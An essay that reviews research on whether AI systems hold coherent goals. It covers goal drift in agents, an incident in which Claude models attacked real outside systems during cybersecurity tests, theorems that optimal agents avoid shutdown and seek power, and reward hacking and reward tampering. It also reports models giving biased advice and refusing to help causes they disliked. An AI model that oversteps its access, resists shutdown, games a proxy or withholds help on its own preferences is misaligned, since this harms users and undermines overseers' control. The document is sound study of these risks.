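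When a user asked which of two entities to support, all five models tended to recommend the one they had preferred. The rank correlations between preferences and recommendations were 0.94 or higher, where 1 means identical rankings. They were this high partly because the two questions are so similar. Asking the models how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities was a more demanding test, and the correlations were still between 0.80 and 0.91.

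The models also refused to give donation advice more often when they liked the entities less, and a user wouldn't necessarily learn why. In a related test, the models answered reading questions to win money for an entity. When one model disliked the entity, it more often said that helping would be cheating.

The effects on the quality of the models' work were much weaker. On the reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit, one showed signs of being less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. The clearest improvement was from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they tested only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

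They suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may overwhelm a model's preferences when a user needs good work. If so, the preferences might matter more in a model with less of this training. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that produce consistent rankings without giving the model a goal. They think the second explanation is more likely.

Either explanation would also fit Zhou and Ackerman's results. But their suggestion that apparently misaligned preferences needn't be a safety concern looks too broad. A model that gives biased advice to millions of people could do harm without trying harder to get what it prefers.

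*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether preferences fitted to language models' answers predict their choices in the last round of several games. The last round is a good test because players have no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with. Someone who relied on the answers would therefore have misjudged how much weight the models gave to their own gain.

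### Budget tests

Economists have also given language models the kind of budget experiment they use with people. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in tasks about risk, waiting, sharing and food. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that the model's average CCEI, which measures how closely choices satisfy GARP, was above 0.997 in all four. People score lower in comparable experiments.

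That result is now mainly of historical interest. It was never strong evidence of a utility function inside the model, because the tests involved two goods and relatively few budgets, and a model that split every budget in half would have scored 1.

Later tests gave more mixed results. Andrews cites 2025 work by Wen, which found that telling a model to answer as an economist or biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. A 2026 study by Tak and colleagues tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found widespread violations, which were less common when models reasoned more.

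Andrews proposes using such tests in training. Developers could generate budget problems, measure how far a model's choices are from satisfying GARP and penalise the difference, without specifying which choices are correct. But the penalty wouldn't determine which utility function fitted the model's choices, so a model could become more consistent in pursuing something harmful. Coherence produced by this training would also be weaker evidence that capable models become coherent on their own.

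### Values, role-play or question format

The language models in two studies had fairly stable rankings of outcomes, at least when asked for them, which suggests that elicited utilities are not entirely an artefact of the question format. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities of the two models they tested stayed much the same. Slama and colleagues also had models rank 36 entities in a single list, and these rankings correlated at 0.91 or more with the rankings from paired choices.

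Changes to the situation have larger effects than changes to the wording. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model tested was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure, for example by calling the purchase a special treat. On average, models chose the premium product more than twice as often with such cues as with practical ones. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple sharing games, but that hiding the social context made this less likely.

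These shifts mean that a utility function fitted in one situation may predict poorly in another, which seriously limits its use for predicting what a model will do. They don't show that the preferences are unreal. A person may reasonably buy better chocolate as a treat than for everyday use, and may care about equality only when another person is involved. People also reverse their preferences when an experimenter asks for a price instead of a choice.

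The role-play interpretation is harder to test. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people and can imitate them, so the utilities might belong to a character it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One network can evidently produce very different sets of preferences on request, so finding a coherent set doesn't show that the network has only one.

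Andrews recommends testing consistency within a fixed role, since it isn't clear that a model should be consistent across roles. This is sensible for measurement, but any single objective found this way would describe the model only in that role. A developer who always presents the model as the same assistant could still find that assistant's utilities useful, but they might predict the model's choices poorly once a user or another program had given it a different role.

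Models also produced better work when told they were world-class writers, so a character's values could in principle influence actions too. If the default assistant were playing someone who cared deeply about pandas, we might expect it to write a better essay when the prize was saving them. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that it isn't playing such a character, or that its role as a diligent assistant matters more than the prize.

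The case for real values would be stronger if researchers could show that a model uses its utilities when it acts. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict elicited utilities from models' internal activity, and the classifiers worked better in larger models. The activity therefore contains information about which outcomes a model will choose, but the model may not use that information in other tasks, or even to make the choices.

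Researchers got better evidence about the maze network by changing the activity that represented the cheese and watching where the agent went. Slama and colleagues suggest similar experiments with language models. If raising a model's internal value for saving pandas changed both its forced choices and its donation advice, the choices and the advice would probably share a cause. If its essays also improved, that cause would look much more like a goal.

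## Observing language models at work on tasks

A language model can make a forced choice in seconds, but it may take a thousand steps over several hours when working on a program. Researchers can repeat a task many times to see whether the model fails in the same way, or follow one long run to see whether it keeps doing what it was asked to do. Both methods test whether the model behaves as if it had a single, stable goal.

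### The same mistake or different ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They ran models repeatedly on the same questions and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is large when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and variance is large when its answers differ from run to run. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

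Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. If we write A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and measure error by squared distance, a correct answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. If a model answers A four times and B six times in ten runs, its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so the squared bias, which is the squared distance from this average to the correct answer, is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The remaining 0.48 is variance, which is 40% of the error.

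| Ten answers, with A correct | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B ten times | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of this split, but the squared version gave similar results.

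They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. The models were leading ones in summer 2025, but much stronger models have since replaced them.

On every task, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The long runs were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent. This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On some questions, a short argument may lead to only one plausible wrong answer, while longer arguments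 can lead to several.

Averaging several answers reduced variance without changing bias. An agent (a model that acts through tools) usually can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and seemed to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, networks learned to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

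### Inconsistent errors with a steady goal

A chess beginner who faces the same position ten times might try several different bad moves. Most of the error would be variance, even though the beginner was trying to win every time. Inconsistent errors can therefore come from a lack of skill as easily as from the lack of a steady goal.

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online critique, makes a similar distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to pursue. It also objects that because error-incoherence is a share of the total error, a model that almost never fails can score very high, like the model in the table with nine correct answers, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that the team had measured how consistent errors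 are across separate runs. They had not studied whether the errors within a single run are related, which matters more for judging whether an agent is pursuing something.

The measure also needs a correct answer to compare with. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can learn about open-ended or hidden goals. A model that concealed an unwanted goal by answering correctly during tests would leave no errors to analyse.

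The study is still reasonable evidence that these models weren't consistently pursuing one wrong goal on the longer tasks, because such a goal should usually have produced similar failures. But it provides little evidence about the successful runs, since a model that solves a problem every time makes no errors to analyze, whether it is pursuing a goal or acting from habit.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities when pursuing a goal they are given, in order to separate goal pursuit from ability. Most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed by this standard.

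### Goal drift

Researchers can also give an agent a goal and see whether it keeps to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agents then received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no direct instruction to change course.

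The researchers measured goal drift by comparing an agent's investments under pressure with those in a run without pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was low emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions greatly reduced drift for both goals.

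In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents tended to keep pursuing profit after it ended. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable shares they already owned than to buy new ones.

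When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so forgetting a distant instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When they instead filled the record with examples of the agent replying in nonsense, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

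Newer models resist pressure better but can still continue another agent's drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in the simulated fund. All except GPT-4o mini kept to the goal of profit for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

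In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Someone who saw only their investments might have thought them committed to a goal that their instructions no longer contained. Habit is a likely explanation, although the news and messages also favoured profit by then.

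These results depend on the task. Menon and colleagues also asked agents to put insured patients first in a hospital queue, while messages and patient deaths pressured them to put the sickest first. Most models that took over from a drifting agent recovered much better in this task than in the investment task, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

### When drift may be a value

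An agent that departs from its instructions, for example by moving a dying patient ahead of an insured one, may be acting on a value it learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, looked for such values by comparing how far agents drifted in each direction between a pair of them. They gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks and an instruction that favoured one value over the other, such as efficiency over security. In some runs, the code contained comments in favour of the value that the instruction ranked lower.

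GPT-5 mini broke the instruction to put efficiency first more often as the tasks went on, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It was much less likely to break an instruction to put security first. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also more likely to abandon instructions that went against security or privacy than ones that supported them, though not in every experiment. But under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up privacy to make data more useful.

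If the agent's goal is whatever its prompt says, GPT-5 mini drifted from that goal. If it already had a preference for security, its values may have stayed the same while it became less likely to follow the prompt. It might also have taken the comments as evidence of what its employer wanted. The difference between the two directions makes a learned preference plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

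Recent agents stay on task for a long time when there is no competing pressure. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build video games from scratch, which typically took hours and around a thousand calls to the model. Another language model reviewed sampled actions from three of the systems and judged that 96% to 100% of each system's sampled actions still served the task.

Agents sometimes departed from their original plans. In the last quarter of the largest projects, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its plan in 91.4% of sampled actions, down from 100% at the start, but all of its sampled actions still served the task. Nearly all the unplanned work was useful, and it typically covered additions approved after the agent wrote its plan. A change of plan is therefore not always drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no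 agreed way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives.

### Reckless pursuit of an assigned task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional exercise. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

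In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as the models often wrote in their reasoning. The September assessment withdrew that confident interpretation and found that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

The evidence was strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs but discounted them while working.

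The researchers then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs that the surroundings were real raised the share of runs in which the model said they were, or might be, from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It abandoned its planned route only after an unambiguous message that the system was live, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to continue. The message should not have stopped a model that specifically wanted to harm real systems, but a model steadily concerned with avoiding harm should have responded to the earlier signs.

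The other models' behaviour is also consistent with pursuing the assigned task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The model was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model looked for other targets after its own became unavailable. When Anthropic reran this incident with an option to end the task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of discovering the problem. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the task.

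Even "finish the task" is too simple a description of what guided Mythos 5. Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest thing in the record, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder, although the instruction still applied. An agent determined to finish regardless of instructions would have ignored the reminder, and one firmly committed to staying within limits would have kept obeying it. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues partly because it has been continuing. This resembles the copying of earlier behaviour in the investment experiments.

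### Where persistence comes from

Watching models at work can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. But the incidents were found by searching for serious misbehaviour, so they can't show how often models act from similar motives in ordinary use.

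Anthropic also drew a conclusion about motive from reading the records, but later revised it. For the revision, it relied heavily on experiments in which researchers changed the evidence or instructions and observed what the model did next. Such experiments can also help distinguish possible causes of persistence. If an agent follows a rewritten prompt, its instructions probably matter more than its habits. If it changes its behavior only when it expects a different grader, it may be seeking reward.

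Looking inside the model can also help. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model moving through a grid towards a goal. They found that its internal activity contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map.

On longer jobs, an agent may stay on task largely because of the text it reads. The game-building agents reread their project's history at every tool call, so a description of the game could guide each step even if the network had no lasting goal of its own. Researchers could test this by removing the game's requirements from that history partway through and seeing what the agents built next.

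## Arguments about what an optimising agent will pursue

If an AI system chose all its actions to serve one goal, we might be able to predict some of them without knowing the goal. Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to keep its goal, since it will probably fetch less coffee if that goal changes. Money, energy, computing power, better technology and greater intelligence help with nearly any goal, so the robot has a reason to seek them too. Bostrom calls these aims instrumental, because they are means to a final goal, and convergent, because agents with very different final goals would share them.

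Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. A superintelligent system's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. It would have reason to act against people without hating them, because they could switch it off and they consume energy and materials that it could use for computing.

An agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but becoming one would take more time than the wealth is worth to him. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe depends on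 the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is much stronger than the claim that power is useful.

### A corridor to three rooms

Suppose an agent at a junction can either enter a room it can never leave, which represents being shut down, or take a corridor to three other rooms and stay in whichever it likes. We don't know what the agent values, so we give each room a random reward from the same range. An agent that cares where it ends up should take the corridor unless the shutdown room has the highest reward. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the corridor is best three times in four.

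Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their theorem covers every way of arranging any set of rewards among the states. At least as many arrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other side, provided that the larger side contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the smaller one. For example, rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 1 can be arranged in 24 ways. The 9 is in the shutdown room in 6 of them and beyond the corridor in the other 18.

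The power of a state here means the average, over random rewards, of the best result the agent could get from that state. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown room has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 3/4, because from there the agent can pick the best of three rooms.

The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man if we keep its rules but replace its scoring with random rewards. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of states, whereas dying leads only to "game over", so most reward functions make it best not to die straight away. Turner and colleagues infer that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, without proving it, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

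The theorem describes optimal policies, which training rarely finds in complex environments. The agent also has to be patient, because one that cares only about its next step compares the shutdown room with the corridor itself and is equally likely to prefer either.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, relaxes the first assumption by considering many ways of making decisions, including random ones. The argument depends on being able to redirect the agent towards different outcomes by changing some setting, such as the reward. Even an agent that always seeks the lowest reward would take the corridor three times in four, because the worst room is also usually beyond it.

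Alex Turner has since criticised the original paper for assuming that a trained agent pursues reward, a view he rejects in his 2022 essay. He now thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with internal goals, whatever reward trained them. To apply them to a real system, we would therefore need to know which internal goals training tends to produce. Those goals won't be random if training works even moderately well. A robot trained to fetch coffee, for example, is more likely to pursue coffee than a randomly chosen state of the world.

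### What follows from random goals

Thorstad objects to counting options. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown room with ten rooms where the agent can only count sheep, in a slightly different way in each. The agent can move freely among these rooms but can never leave them. There are now 13 final rooms, and the best one is on the shutdown side ten times in thirteen. If the theorem were a good guide to behaviour, engineers could make agents accept shutdown by adding pointless rooms.

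A sensible agent would presumably value all ten sheep-counting rooms about equally, so adding them would change little. But then we can't predict an agent's behaviour by counting rooms, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown relied on that count. This seems a valid criticism of the theorem, but it does less damage to Omohundro's informal argument, which doesn't count states. If a goal concerns the outside world and needs the agent's work, switching the agent off hinders that goal however many kinds of "off" there are.

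Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires, but lets it care about its actions as well as their outcomes. In a single choice between any two actions, it is then equally likely to prefer either. When choices come in sequence, though, it can be more likely to prefer one action. For example, if each day it can take that day's prize or wait for the next, through a long list of prizes, it will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be its favourite.

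However, a preference for having more choices later can conflict with a preference for survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. With ten rounds, the agent has eleven possible plans: take the safe option in one of the ten rounds, or play roulette every time. If it is equally likely to follow any of these plans, it has a ten in eleven chance of playing roulette in the first round.

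Gallow does find support for the claim that agents will keep their goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose freely between A and B, or change them so that it will choose A. If it keeps them, it gets whichever it prefers of "keep and get A" and "keep and get B", while if it changes them, it gets "change and get A". If the values of these three outcomes are random and independent, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three.

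Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal at noon isn't failing to pursue any goal it has after noon. They may be right about what rationality requires, but we can still predict that an optimising agent will try to preserve its goals. An agent that wants coffee, and decides at 11:59 by comparing how much coffee each future contains, will prefer the future in which it goes on wanting coffee.

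Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. If an option lets an agent bring about everything it could have brought about otherwise, and lets it shift the odds further in every direction, then any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything will choose it. Most real choices give an agent more of one kind of influence and less of another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can have one of two powers:

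| Power | Probabilities | Agent that finds one outcome terrible (0) and the rest good (1) | Agent that finds one outcome good (1) and the rest worthless (0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule out one outcome | 1/3 for each of the others | 1 | 1/3 |
| Favour one outcome | 1/2 for that one, 1/6 for each of the others | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The first agent should choose the power to rule out an outcome, and the second should choose the power to favour one. So predicting which power an agent will want requires knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power would predict the choices of agents with random goals.

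He thinks the argument is more useful for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to almost any maximiser. It would be less useful for understanding AI systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope to gain such power and trying to is dangerous. The power of advanced AI systems relative to their rivals could therefore matter as much as what the systems want.

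### Maximising a proxy

The arguments so far concern an agent whose goal is unknown. Designers usually try to give a system a particular goal, but they often have to use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Thorstad mentions an agent whose designers rewarded it for seeing few dry tomato plants. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The number of dry plants it could see was a reasonable measure of its work until it found this way to lower the number without watering.

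A tutoring system might give a pupil up to six hours of lessons a week, divided between drill and explanation. Its proxy reward is test scores, to which an hour of drill adds 2 and an hour of explanation adds 1. The school wants understanding, to which an hour of drill adds 1 and an hour of explanation adds 2. Starting from no lessons, training adds hours in the proportion that raises test scores most efficiently, which is two hours of drill for each hour of explanation. Once all six hours are used, the system can raise scores further only by replacing explanation with drill.

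| Stage of training | Drill | Explanation | Test scores | Understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| The week is full | 4 hours | 2 hours | 10 | 8 |
| Test scores reach their maximum | 6 hours | 0 hours | 12 | 6 |

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that when the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same score.

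Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing. If two reward functions have weights that differ in more than scale, some change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. For example, a tutor who swaps an hour of explanation for an hour of drill adds 1 to test scores and takes 1 from understanding. The same conflict can arise when a proxy reward merely leaves something out. If drill and explanation matter equally but the proxy counts only drill, replacing two hours of explanation with one hour of drill raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

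Unhackable proxies are possible if the agent has few options. If the tutor can only offer one, two or three hours of both, test scores and understanding always rise together. The theorem shows only that a bad exchange exists. The agent might never find that exchange in training, or the exchange might do little harm, so a hackable proxy can still work well in practice.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied what happens as training continues. Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In about a fifth of the cases they simulated, true reward rose at first and later fell, as understanding does in the table.

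They explain this geometrically, drawing each reward as an arrow that points in the direction in which it rises fastest. For the tutor, the arrows for test scores and understanding are about 37 degrees apart. Early training follows the test-score arrow, so understanding rises too. Once the week is full, training has to move along that limit, about 72 degrees from the test-score arrow, and in this case understanding falls.

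Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Suppose the designers know that the true reward is within some angle of the proxy. Subtracting that angle from 90 degrees gives a limit, and the true reward must rise as long as the direction of training stays within that limit of the proxy arrow. With an angle of 37 degrees, the limit is 53 degrees. The tutor's training should therefore stop when the week is full, because its direction then turns to 72 degrees from the proxy arrow.

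The rule guarantees that true reward doesn't fall, but not that it ends up high. Six hours of explanation would have given an understanding of 12, but the rule stops at 8. The rule can also stop too soon. If only drill had mattered, the true reward would have been even closer to the proxy, and further training would have raised it from 4 to 6. The main difficulty is that designers need to know roughly how wrong their proxy is, but they may have chosen the proxy because they couldn't measure what they wanted.

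### Taking control of the reward

Even a perfect measure could fail if the agent can interfere with how the measurement reaches it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, imagine a box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera sees.

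The agent could test these hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that the world doesn't need to be good for the reward to be high. It would then have a reason to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible, and to stop people who might take the paper away. More energy could always make the setup slightly safer from accidents, so the agent would compete with people who need energy for things like growing food.

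This requires an agent that plans far ahead to get reward, along with several other premises:

- It is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
- It understands the value of testing them, and the test is cheap.
- It has no strong built-in tendency to favour the hypothesis its designers intended.
- Some available course of action would let it control the reward.
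- It can defeat people who try to stop it.

The first premises are plausible for a very advanced planner. It is more doubtful that the agent would plan to get reward, since training can produce agents that pursue something else, such as reaching the right-hand end of a video game level. An agent that pursued good results in the world would have no reason to use the paper. The experiments with o3 suggest that language models can become sensitive to what a grader rewards, but this differs from trying to keep a reward signal high forever. An agent that pursued only the next few minutes of reward would also gain much less from taking over.

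### Why people rarely act like maximisers

People plan ahead, but most don't try to seize everything that would help them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Steven Byrnes proposes that this is because the brain's reward function includes an approval reward. We feel good when someone whose attention we have seems pleased with us, and bad when they seem displeased. The brain extends this to people we only imagine, so we can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

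In Byrnes's account, approval also affects long-term plans. Someone saving for a car probably feels proud of saving, and may tell their friends about it. They therefore get some of the reward straight away, although they seem to be accepting something unpleasant now for a benefit in three months.

The most important effect is on what people want to want. An agent that only wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting to, because keeping that goal makes a cure more likely. People mostly judge their own desires by whether someone they admire would approve of those desires. If their friends admire those who grow and change their minds, they have no particular reason to keep their present goals. On this account, people are an exception to the argument that agents will preserve their goals because of a specific feature of their reward, not because they are too foolish to follow the argument.

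Engineers couldn't reproduce the effects of approval reward just by rewarding good behaviour. Byrnes expects that someone who secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules would get a robot that wanted to be noticed following the rules. The robot would be rather like the late version of o3 that kept its promises after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Approval reward differs because it responds to a person's thoughts, including their intentions, as well as to what others can see. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to build it into an AI system.

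Byrnes concludes that advanced agents trained by reinforcement learning would be ruthless by default. Language models may be different, because they pick up some human behaviour by learning to imitate people. He takes no position on whether this would last as they become more capable, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence. The question he leaves open is important because the most capable systems today are language models.

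Byrnes's account is still a hypothesis. It depends on a proposed circuit in the hypothalamus, and the everyday examples would also fit a theory in which people learn to value approval because it brings them other benefits. One reader suggests that a rational agent facing great uncertainty would also learn to do what its community approves of. Byrnes replies that a capable agent would learn when following that rule no longer benefits it. As an example, he says he usually wears boots in the snow but sometimes leaves them off, because he understands why he wears them.

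Another reader objects that Byrnes treats ruthlessness as the natural state of intelligence, when nearly all the intelligent beings we know are social. Curiosity, playfulness and attachment to particular people and places also guide human lives. Byrnes answers that about 1% of people are close to sociopathic, and that others can use their understanding of people against an enemy. This is good evidence that social understanding can exist without kindness, but it isn't evidence that intelligence without an approval reward would be devoted to a single goal.

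Approval might also be an unsafe motive for a powerful system. A reader of the essay describes replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose. They say they then began to feel proud of selfish actions and were hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. An AI system that could edit itself might do the same much more thoroughly, or it might deceive people to win their approval. Byrnes shares these worries and doesn't claim that approval reward would make AI safe.

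### Designs that avoid a single maximand

An alternative is to build agents that don't maximise anything. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers could avoid building systems that optimise long-term goals to an extreme, especially at intermediate levels of capability. On this view, a safe AI's long-term goals wouldn't need to have good results under extreme optimisation.

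Satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option that is good enough. Its effect depends on how the agent searches. Suppose the rooms at the junction have rewards between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 is acceptable. An agent that considers the shutdown room first will accept it half the time, while a maximiser will choose it a quarter of the time. But an agent that lists all the acceptable rooms and picks one at random will still take the corridor three times in four. Satisficing also doesn't rule out extreme plans, since seizing the local power station may be a good enough way for a robot to keep a house warm.

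Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a way to make extreme plans less likely. The designers start with a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might make, and the agent picks at random from the best 1% of them. If the ordinary plans cause an average of £1 of damage, the agent's plans can cause at most £100 on average, even if all the damage comes from that top 1%. This limit is useful only if the plans in the starting range do little damage on average. If the starting range gives every possible plan an equal chance, and most of those are plans no person would consider, the power-seeking results apply to this agent too. The agent also gives up any plan much better than the ones people would think of.

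Elliott Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences to deal with shutdown. The agent has preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. When it faces a risk of shutdown, it compares its options separately for each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is.

Suppose an agent does 4 units of work if someone shuts it down early and 10 if not. It can spend 1 unit of work on blocking the off switch, which cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%.

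| | Work if shut down early | Work if not | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Block the switch | 3 | 9 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 |

An agent that maximises expected work blocks the switch, because its expected work is 8.4 if it does and 7 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Blocking gives 3 instead of 4 at one length and 9 instead of 10 at the other, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It can still do its job well, since it prefers more work to less at every length.

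This works because blocking the switch usually takes at least some time or effort. Otherwise, the agent would have no reason to avoid blocking it and might do so by chance. The design also leaves other risks. The agent could still seek resources such as computing power, which could help it do more work whether its run is short or long. Developers would also have to train these preferences into the agent, which could go wrong in the same ways as training any other goal.

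### Predictions for a bundle of drives

Some of Omohundro's and Bostrom's predictions could also apply to an agent with many drives, if the drives are of the right kind:

| Prediction | What would make it likely for a bundle of drives |
| --- | --- |
| It resists shutdown | A strong drive concerns results after the shutdown, and no stronger drive favours accepting it |
| It acquires resources | Some drives remain unsatisfied, and getting more resources doesn't conflict much with the others |
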